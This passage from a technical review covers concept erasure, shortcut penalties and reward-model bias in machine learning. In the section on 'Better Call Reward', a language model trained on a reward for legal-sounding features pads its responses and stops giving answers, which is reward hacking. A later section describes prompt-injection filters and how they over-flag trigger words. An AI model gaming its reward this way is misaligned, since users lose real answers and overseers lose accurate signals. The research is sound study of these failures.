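| Collapsed lung, small neural network, all images | .918 | .897 | .903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | .870 | .771 | .767 |

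Some of the original accuracy came from using the tube as a shortcut, so the fall from .907 to .731 overstates the loss of real diagnostic information. But AUC also fell from .886 to .808 in the comparison without tubes, where this shortcut is unavailable. The loss was greatest for patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube, as we would expect from the surgeon example.

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the overall loss for the linear classifier. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could identify the tube about equally well after either method, so LEACE's extra damage gave no extra protection against this attacker. TC-LEACE follows the same idea as Ravfogel and colleagues' refinement, and it needs enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis. Each test fold contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the estimates for that group are uncertain.

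The small neural network lost much less performance than the linear classifier because LEACE had hidden most of the information from linear classifiers without destroying it. For the same reason, a nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube. How much LEACE reduces performance and how well it hides the tube therefore depend partly on what kind of classifier uses the representation.

The losses were much smaller when the property and the main task were weakly related. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities with four networks. The main component of the linear loss comes from comparisons between people who differ in the removed attribute. It averaged between .011 and .014 in AUC, but between .031 and .039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. A formula using only measurements from before the removal predicted this component with an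 average error of about .003, so developers can estimate much of the loss in advance. TC-LEACE's benefit also appeared mainly in strongly associated pairs, and its improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Removing a property can improve results when the property is irrelevant to the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about each document's language from its embedding. Searches for a summary of the same Swiss court case in another language then found the match more often in every comparison except one, where the results were already perfect. A summary's language does not affect which case it describes, so removing it discarded little information that the search needed.

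Nonlinear methods face the same trade-off. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) varied how strongly one hidden variable depended on the property to be removed. Recovery of the property stayed at chance level throughout, and two independent variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, but information about the dependent variable declined as the dependence grew. To account for this loss, *MANCE* (2026) limits how much accuracy a removal method may lose on other concepts, then compares methods by how well a newly trained nonlinear probe can still recover the property.

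### Concept vectors in image networks

In image networks, developers can describe a visual property by a concept vector v, a direction in the representation that separates images with the property from images without it. The letters on Zhang and colleagues' knee X-rays are an example of such a property. A linear probe is one way to find v. A penalty can then discourage the output f from changing in that direction:

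L_proxy = Σ (v · ∂f/∂z)²

This is Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty applied to one direction of the representation instead of to individual pixels. It has the same weakness as INLP if v is tilted. Suppose the first number now describes the disease and the second describes the letters, with v = (0.5, 0.866). A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores the letters, but its penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. The nearest weights with no penalty are (0.75, −0.433), the same weights that the fair profession classifier effectively had after the projection, and they do use the letters. A large λ can therefore make the classifier use the letters, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

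Another approach corrects the representation after training. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) found that one such method, P-ClArC, harmed predictions on clean images because it suppresses the concept direction in every image. The paper's own version, R-ClArC, applies the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact seems to be present, and it harmed those predictions less.

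A correction applied only to X-rays with letters still affects those images, and it depends on recognising them. Suppose the developer uses the same tilted vector to detect the letters. An X-ray without letters but with strong signs of disease, at (3, 0), scores 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, while an X-ray with letters and no signs of disease, at (0, 1), scores 0.866. Any threshold low enough to catch the letters would also trigger the correction on the first image and weaken its evidence of disease.

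## Do reward models and safety filters show the same failure?

A reward model is a classifier of preferences. It gives a score r to an answer, and it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a label for the one that people preferred. Developers use reward models to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual formula, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets it out, comes from Bradley and Terry's work of 1952:

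P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.73.

If people preferred the longer answer somewhat more often, the reward model can learn to add points for length. The effect of this error grows when developers train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection). Suppose quality and length are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and r = quality + 0.5 · length. The higher-scoring of two random answers is on average 0.25 standard deviations longer than a typical answer. With the same reward model, the highest-scoring of 64 is about 1.05 standard deviations longer.

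*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the measured improvement from RLHF.

### Length as padding and as content

A long answer may contain padding or steps that the reader needs, and a penalty on length lowers the score for both. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, where correctness does not depend on length. For each question, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct answer to 477 words on average without changing the result. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the long correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the short correct answer to the incorrect one.

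The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the correct answer, before and after Fein and colleagues removed length information from the model's internal representation.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Long, before | Concise, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
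| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, so its 83.7% came from favouring long answers. The four newer models made the opposite error. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove a preference for length. That is plausible, but they did not train a comparison model without the curation, and expanding the answers may have made them worse in other ways.

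On RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, the same four models' scores still had a positive rank correlation with answer length, between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who looked only at this correlation would conclude that the models still favoured long answers, but a stronger length penalty would probably make them reject even more long correct answers.

### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues computed the difference between the mean representations of long and concise correct answers, and projected it out, as in one step of INLP. Both answers in each pair solve the same problem correctly, so the direction should contain little information about correctness, a safeguard the tilted gender probe lacked.

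The projection reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy gap between concise and long answers from 25 points to about 6, with no loss on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B improved on long answers by only two points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell by 37 points, but it had shown no ability to judge maths on answers of similar length, so the fall did not reflect a loss of that ability.

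The projection did little harm elsewhere. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no worse than the original, using a margin of five points. That margin is generous, but the largest fall among the newer models was only 1.9 points. They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new maths questions. The chosen answers were correct 62.8% of the time with the projection and 62.1% without it. The gain is small, but length cannot inflate it because the answers were scored only on correctness.

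### Corrections across all questions

An alternative by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward varies with length across all answers and subtracts that estimate from the reward. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval test, this reduced the mean absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same instruction, and among those the mean absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, so the model now favoured shorter answers.

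For example, suppose the answers to a simple question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while the answers to a complex question have 500 and 600 words and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but across all four answers the best-fitting line rises by 0.47 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but it also makes the longer answer to each question score 0.47 points lower than the shorter one.

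The projection reduced the correlation within instructions to 0.035. Fein and colleagues then compared the selected answers by length-controlled win rate, which adjusts a judge's preferences for differences in length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, this adjustment raises the test's agreement with a large public ranking of chatbots from 0.94 to 0.98. The projection won 51.1% of comparisons on average against answers chosen by the uncorrected reward models, and Huang and colleagues' method won 49.7%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the projection did worse than no correction, winning 46.2%. In this test, the length direction came from the longest and shortest answers to each instruction, which may also have differed in quality.

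Huang and colleagues' method did better on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, where it raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. However, length can affect scores on such benchmarks. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2 for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and formatting were the main features of the rejected answers. A reward model could therefore score higher on that part by marking down long answers whatever their quality.

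### Other ways to correct length and format

Several other papers report that a correction preserved or improved quality. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a reward model with standard training correlated with length at 0.533. Language models trained with the corrected reward did no worse on reasoning and knowledge, and sometimes did better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line, and reports improvements on several benchmarks.

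*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that its method outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. At stronger settings, its reward models ranked shorter answers higher, which the paper takes as evidence of less bias. But a model that unfairly penalises long answers would also rank shorter ones higher, so the ranking alone cannot show that bias fell.

Whether length is padding depends on the question. *CoLD* (2025) describes an earlier method that separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them according to the question. This suits the problem better than a uniform penalty if the method can tell which questions need long answers.

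To isolate the effect of formatting, developers can hold the content constant. *SteerRM* (2026) uses 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain text and one with formatting such as headings and bold type, to find the parts of a reward model that respond to format. *RewardExplainer* (2026) changes the training data instead. It keeps the preferred answer unchanged, rewrites the rejected one to include the superficial feature, and retrains the reward model on these pairs. This teaches the model that the feature does not make an answer better, but too many such pairs could teach it that the feature makes an answer worse.

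### Agreement and confidence

Fein and colleagues had less success with sycophancy, here a preference for answers that agree with the user. They used projection to try to remove the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B originally accepted a user's wrong suggestion on 36.5% of the questions it otherwise judged correctly. After the projection, this fell to 16.0%. But correct suggestions also helped less often, on 16.8% of the questions it otherwise got wrong, down from 57.0%. Users are often right, so agreement with them is partly evidence of a good answer, and the projection removed that evidence too.

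When Fein and colleagues corrected how reward models score statements of confidence, the effect depended on the strength of the correction. An ideal reward model prefers "confidence: high" when an answer is correct and "confidence: low" when it is wrong. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully subtracting the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much lowered it to 0.01. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, subtracting half the full amount raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, while subtracting the full amount lowered it to 0.10.

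### Trigger words in safety filters

Safety filters screen the text that enters a language model. They can wrongly flag harmless text because of a single word, as toxicity classifiers do with identity words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) studied filters for prompt injection, text meant to override a language model's instructions. The word "ignore" is common in such text, so some filters flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu call this over-defence.

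Their test, NotInject, has 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three trigger words. They found these words by comparing word frequencies in harmless and malicious texts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise filter the list. The table gives results in per cent for some of the filters they tested. GPT-4o is a general language model that they instructed to act as a filter.

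| Filter | Passed, harmless with trigger words | Passed, other harmless text | Detected, malicious text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

NotInject contains no malicious text, so a filter that never flagged anything would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 came close to that score, but when tested on malicious text, it missed more than 70%.

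InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own filter. To find its trigger words without a fixed list, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one the filter flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these sentences to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch. They also tried a 2021 method that adds a penalty to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

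| Training | Passed, harmless with trigger words | Detected, malicious text |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 2021 method | 86.7% | 65.5% |
| 500 added sentences | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 added sentences | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 added sentences | 92.6% | 71.1% |

The 2021 method reduced false alarms almost as much as adding 1,000 sentences did, but it lowered detection by ten points, while the added sentences raised it slightly. With 2,000 added sentences, detection was lower than with no remedy. Li and Liu chose 1,000 by comparing averages on the test sets, so a developer who had to choose the number in advance might do worse.

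The improvement on NotInject is probably also inflated, because the same language model wrote the test sentences and the added training sentences from similar instructions. On a separate set of difficult harmless texts, which provides more independent evidence, the filter's pass rate rose less, from 87.9% to 91.2%.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that newer filters raise fewer false alarms on NotInject. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three (3 of 113). For another filter, Granite, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. The LlamaGuard3 result shows why these rates should be read together with detection rates.

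### Rewarding the look of legal writing

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for three surface features:

reward = 1.0 · citations + 0.7 · legal terms + 0.3 · words

The proxy reward measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three, and did not include correctness. A separate true reward gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

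On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a final "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The true reward is a poor measure of this collapse because it counts a missing answer as zero. These figures imply that the reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04.

The likely cause is a limit of 256 tokens per response. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and reward increased with length up to a point beyond the limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit.

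The paper also offers a proof that giving no answer is the best policy under this reward. But the proof assumes that a text can have the same surface features with or without an answer, and then both versions earn the same reward. Leaving out the answer is strictly better only if texts with answers are shorter or contain fewer of the rewarded features. After training, the model was right in 65.7% of the roughly 35 answers it still gave, compared with 55.6% before. This sample is too small to show whether its legal reasoning changed, and the experiment used only one model and one random seed.

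Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect text that merely looks expert. The score depended mostly on length, so after training it was near its maximum for nearly every response and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. As with attribution methods, a check is of little use if it measures the same thing as the proxy.

This experiment used a reward, which differs from a proxy penalty in two ways. A penalty normally accompanies a classification loss that still favours correct labels, whereas no term here favoured correct answers. A squared attribution also cannot fall below zero, so the gain from reducing it is limited. The size of the collapse is therefore weak evidence about penalties. But in both cases, training can damage anything the objective leaves out, which here was the answer itself. A penalty on length could do similar damage by removing steps that the reader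 needs.

### When selecting for high scores helps

Whether strong selection helps or harms depends partly on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. They ask what happens to the expected goal among cases with M above a threshold m, as m rises without limit:

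- In the benign form, the goal still rises to its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases falls to zero.
- In the weak form, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong form, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

Extreme values become rare very quickly in a distribution with a light tail, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in one with a heavy tail. Suppose the goal exceeds x with probability e^(−x), a light tail, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², a heavy one. The error is then about 220 times as likely as the goal to exceed 10. A proxy score above 10 therefore almost always reflects a large error, and selecting for even higher scores does little for the goal. The table gives the outcomes when goal and error are independent.

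| | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed goal | Benign | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed goal | No Goodhart effect | Depends on the two tails |

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main contribution concerns errors that depend on the goal. If both are normally distributed with mean 0, the expected goal among the selected cases is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

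where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They show that the outcome is benign if the goal varies more than the error. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the expected goal is 0.8m. The condition matters, because with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 the same formula gives −0.25m, and the goal gets worse as the proxy improves. This could happen if a reward model greatly overvalued padding and padded answers were usually worse.

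Their example of the strong form combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a lighter tail. At k = 3, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal to about one hundredth. Lighter tails speed up the decline in this example, but heavier tails are worse when the error is independent of the goal.

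These results describe very strong selection, which is closer to how developers use reward models than to a mild penalty. Best-of-64 selection keeps only the top 1.6% of answers, and reinforcement learning can push further. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept improving. A mild penalty only slightly changes the classifier that ordinary training would produce. It can still do harm, for example by suppressing a core feature, but that harm does not depend on rare, extreme errors. A very large λ, or a strict constraint like the one Ferreira and colleagues imposed, is closer to very strong selection.

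Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results do not establish the first claim, because the outcome varies with the tails and with how the error depends on the goal. The two call for measuring these tails in real applications. The second claim is more convincing, because a result about the limit does not give the score at which harm begins. Developers can still look for that point during training if they have a measure of quality that the reward model does not influence, such as whether maths answers are correct.

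## When does penalising a proxy help?

Several penalties in the experiments so far worked as intended. Liu and Avci's penalty on identity terms reduced false alarms and hardly changed how much abuse the classifier missed, and Zhang and colleagues' activation penalty nearly eliminated the planted letters' effect on chest X-ray networks. Whether a penalty helps depends on the feature, how the data arose, the form of the penalty and how the developer sets its strength.

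### The concept must not need the feature

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as the punctuation in a review. Others, such as negation words, affect the label in a way that depends on the context. A classifier should ignore punctuation, but it can't ignore negation, because a reader has to notice the "not" in "not good" to understand the review.

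Two quantities from the theory of causation make this distinction precise. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would have been different without the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Punctuation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad review, while negation is necessary but not sufficient.

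The same applies to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In MultiNLI, negation words are more common in contradictions, so a network can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. If the first sentence is "The shop is open", then "The shop is not open" contradicts it and "The shop is not closed" follows from it. Deleting "not" reverses the correct answer in both cases. A classifier whose output does not depend on "not" gives the same answer with and without the word, so it must get exactly two of these four sentences wrong. Self-training can recover some of what a removed feature contributed, but it would not help here because the classifier cannot infer from the other words whether "not" was present.

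A suitable penalty would stop the classifier from treating "not" as a general sign of contradiction but still let the word change the answer in individual sentences. Adding "not" creates a contradiction in one of the example sentences and removes one from the other, so its average effect is zero. A penalty on the average effect, like the one Kennedy and colleagues used for group names, would therefore be small for a correct classifier, whereas a penalty on the change in each sentence would be large.

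Joshi and colleagues say the distinction also explains why some networks still represent a spurious feature after developers have reduced the networks' reliance on it. A network must represent negation to handle it correctly, so detecting negation with a probe is not a sign of failure.

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature spurious, and the definition affects which features a developer would penalise. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views. On one view, every simple correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, since a dataset whose labels follow from single words is too easy to test understanding. On the other, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. Under the first view, the link between "terrible" and bad reviews is spurious, and penalising it would suppress useful evidence. The causal view avoids this, but applying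 it requires knowledge that the training labels don't contain. In the two-feature model, removing the word helped only if less than half of its influence was real, and the labels were the same in both cases.

### The penalty must fit the causal structure

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) starts from stress tests in which someone changes one property of an input and checks whether the output changes. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to the property if its output would have been the same whatever value the property had taken. Developers often can't produce enough edited examples to train for this directly, but they can penalise departures from the statistical patterns that an invariant classifier would show in ordinary data. These patterns depend on the data's causal structure, and according to the paper, a method designed for one structure may work badly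 in another.

In medical images, the disease causes the image's appearance. On He and colleagues' chest X-rays, a perfect detector that ignores tubes and outputs 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would average 0.88 on images with a chest tube and 0.11 on images without one. Penalising the difference between these averages would make the detector worse. The penalty should compare only images with the same diagnosis, because the perfect detector's average on those is the same with or without a tube.

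In comment moderation, the text comes first and the label depends on how raters judge it. Suppose two forums have the same mix of comments, with severities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally common, and a comment's wording reveals which forum it came from. Forum A's raters mark severities 3 and 4 as toxic, and forum B's stricter raters also mark severity 2. The table gives the average output of a classifier that outputs each comment's severity and ignores the forum.

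| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Comments labelled toxic | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Comments labelled harmless | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The overall averages are equal, but the averages among comments with the same label differ by half a point. Penalising these differences would push the classifier to add half a point to the score of every comment from forum B, which would eliminate both differences. Comparing averages within each label, which suits the X-rays, would therefore make this classifier rely on the forum. Comparing the overall averages works here only because the two forums have equally severe comments. If forum B's comments were more severe, a good classifier should give them a higher average.

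Even a penalty that suits the causal structure gives only partial protection. A classifier can give both forums the same average score and still rely on which forum a comment comes from, for example by scoring some of forum B's comments too high and others too low.

### The method must separate causes from shortcuts

Developers who can't identify the shortcut may hope that a general penalty on large weights will remove it. In *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo examine this for linear models. Their models have three kinds of features: known causes of the label (C), unknown causes (U) and shortcuts (S). The developer can't distinguish U from S and therefore penalises both. They consider five penalties on the weights β:

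- L1 adds up the absolute weights of U and S, which tends to set some of them to exactly zero.
- L2 adds up their squares, which tends to spread weight over correlated features.
- EYE, short for Expert Yielded Estimates, combines the L1 penalty with a term that also includes the known causes: ‖β_US‖₁ + √(‖β_US‖₁² + ‖β_C‖₂²).
- Causal regularisation divides each squared weight by the probability that the feature causes the label.
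- Causal effect regularisation divides each squared weight by the feature's estimated effect on the label.

According to their Proposition 1, L1 and EYE can increase a shortcut's weight, whereas the three penalties based on squares never do. One of their simulations shows that the claim about L1 is right. The label was 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, and the shortcut in the training data was S = −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂. The label therefore equalled 4C₁ + S, so the model could replace its weights of 1 and 2 on the unknown causes with a single weight on S. With standardised features, this lowered the L1 penalty from 3 to about 2.3. The model then failed on test data in which S was random.

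### How an L2 penalty can increase a shortcut's weight

The claim about L2 is false. Suppose that the label equals U, and that U and S both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Ordinary training gives U a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the weights satisfy

(1 + λ)·β_U + 0.8·β_S = 1  and  0.8·β_U + (1 + λ)·β_S = 0.8

At λ = 0.5, the solution is β_U ≈ 0.53 and β_S ≈ 0.25. The penalty has nearly halved the weight of the real cause and added weight to a shortcut that previously had none. If S is independent of U when the model is used, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.28. The shortcut's weight peaks at λ = 0.6 and then falls, but it stays above zero for every finite λ and keeps growing relative to the cause's weight.

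The paper's assumptions, including those in its supplement, do not rule out this case. They require that C and U together contain all the causes and that the label is a linear function of them, and both conditions hold here. The error in the proof comes after it converts the features into uncorrelated combinations. It correctly shows that the penalty shrinks each combination's weight, but then treats these weights as those of the original features. In the example, the sum of the two original weights shrinks from 1 to 0.78 and their difference from 1 to 0.29. The shortcut's weight is half the gap between the sum and the difference, so it grows from 0 to about 0.25 even though both shrink.

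In the two-feature model, the penalty acted only on the listed word and always reduced its weight. L2 also shrinks the weight of the real cause, so the shortcut takes over part of the cause's role. The proof has the same gap for the two causal penalties, but these penalties can come much closer to the intended result. If the developer penalises S a thousand times as heavily as U, the shortcut's weight in the example rises only to 0.0005, while the weight of U falls to 0.67.

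The paper's own simulations also contradict the claim. In one series, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between U and S in the training data and made S random in the test data. The table gives the test mean squared error.

| Correlation of U and S in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
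| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 helped when U and S were almost uncorrelated, but at a correlation of 0.41 it made the error six times as large as with no penalty. The training error never exceeded 0.00003, so monitoring it would not have revealed the increase.

Causal effect regularisation did well throughout, but the researchers had set its weights by hand, assigning the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other feature an effect of 1. The result shows that the penalty works when the developer already knows which feature is the shortcut, but leaves open whether anyone could have estimated those effects from the data.

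Proposition 2 gives conditions under which each penalty removes the shortcut completely, for one feature of each kind and S = δ_C·C + δ_U·U. If δ_C and δ_U are positive, the condition for an L1 penalty on all three weights is δ_C + δ_U ≤ 1, because using C and U directly then adds no more to the penalty than using S. Standardising the features does not guarantee this. The paper says it makes δ_C and δ_U add up to 1, but if C and U are uncorrelated, it makes δ_C² + δ_U² equal 1. Values of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy that equation but add up to 1.4, so the model can lower its penalty by using the shortcut.

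The results on real data were mixed. The penalties worked at suitable strengths on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in training and was reversed in the test. On MultiNLI, the researchers arranged the data so that negation words went with contradictions in training and with the opposite label in the test. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on negation but also harmed predictions. The researchers suggest that correlations between the features caused the harm. Another possible reason is that the task needs negation, as Joshi and colleagues' distinction implies. In a third test, on length of stay in intensive care, ten artificial shortcuts derived from the outcome were hard to suppress.

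### The measure must track reliance beyond the training examples

A developer who knows the shortcut still has to measure reliance on it correctly. The function tanh(10·x₂), for example, was flat at every training example even though x₂ determined its output. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem with Gaussian processes, a standard way to fit smooth curves to data. The analysis forces the slope with respect to a shortcut to be zero at every training example. According to the paper's first theorem, moving the shortcut by δ can still change the output by an amount that grows with δ and with how quickly the fitted curves typically vary.

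A gradient penalty works reliably only if the classifier is a very smooth function. Developers usually make a neural network smooth by shrinking all its weights, which also makes it less sensitive to core features. Heo and colleagues illustrate the need for smoothness with a small network and two input features. With a gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes ran in the right direction at the training examples but curved between them. It became straight only when they also shrank the weights strongly.

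Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the correct label anyway:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y)

Here ℓ is the classification loss, and m is 1 for features a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The maximum is over all changes ε up to a chosen size. One version, PGD-Ex, searches in small steps for the most damaging change. Another, IBP-Ex, calculates bounds on the output that hold for every allowed change, but these become too loose in large networks. A second theorem limits how much the output can change. The closer every possible input is to one covered in training, the tighter this limit is, so the function does not have to be very smooth.

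Changing the inputs works less well when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Suppose that D irrelevant features each equal the label and that one core feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the fitted weights are

1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature  and  K/(D + K) for the core feature

With K = 10, a single irrelevant feature gets 9% of the total weight, but 90 of them together get 90%. When the model averages many of these features, most of their noise cancels out, so the average remains a reliable shortcut. An image background can contain thousands of irrelevant pixels.

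Heo and colleagues therefore combined these perturbations with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. The table shows each network's percentage accuracy on the group of test images where it did worst.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
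| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Half of each digit image was a decoy that revealed the digit in training and indicated a wrong one in the test. Combining the gradient penalty with IBP-Ex did so well because the two methods had opposite weaknesses. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to both the decoy and the digit, while IBP-Ex preserved sensitivity to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy.

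The leaf task was to detect disease, and ordinary networks relied on the nutrient solution in the background. The test images had a uniform background, so any method that reduced reliance on the background had an advantage.

Heo and colleagues report that their combined methods reduced errors by 20% to 90% relative to the best earlier method. By the worst-group figures, the reductions were 92% on the digits, 37% on the leaves and 17% on the skin lesions. In the skin dataset, half of the harmless lesions appear next to a coloured patch, and the ordinary network tended to classify harmless lesions without a patch as cancer. PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on these lesions from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. Worst-group accuracy therefore improved, but a clinic might not accept a network that misses 30% of cancers instead of 20%.

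### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single penalty called R4. It penalises the largest gradient found anywhere within a distance ε of the training example, moving only the marked features:

L_proxy = max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖, over all changes ξ up to size ε

For tanh(10·x₂), the steepest slope within a distance of 0.5 from the training example x₂ = 1 is 0.002, but within a distance of 1 it is 10. The penalty therefore reflects the model's reliance on x₂ only if ε is large enough to reach the steep part. If it is, a low penalty limits reliance directly, because when the slope never exceeds δ between two values of a feature, switching between them changes the output by at most δ times the distance between them.

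Finding the exact maximum is impractical in a large network, so R4 has three approximate versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes, Adv-R4 searches step by step, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first three datasets contain artificial shortcuts.

| Training | Digits | Small skin images | Film reviews | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
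| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | | 71.5 | 82.3 |

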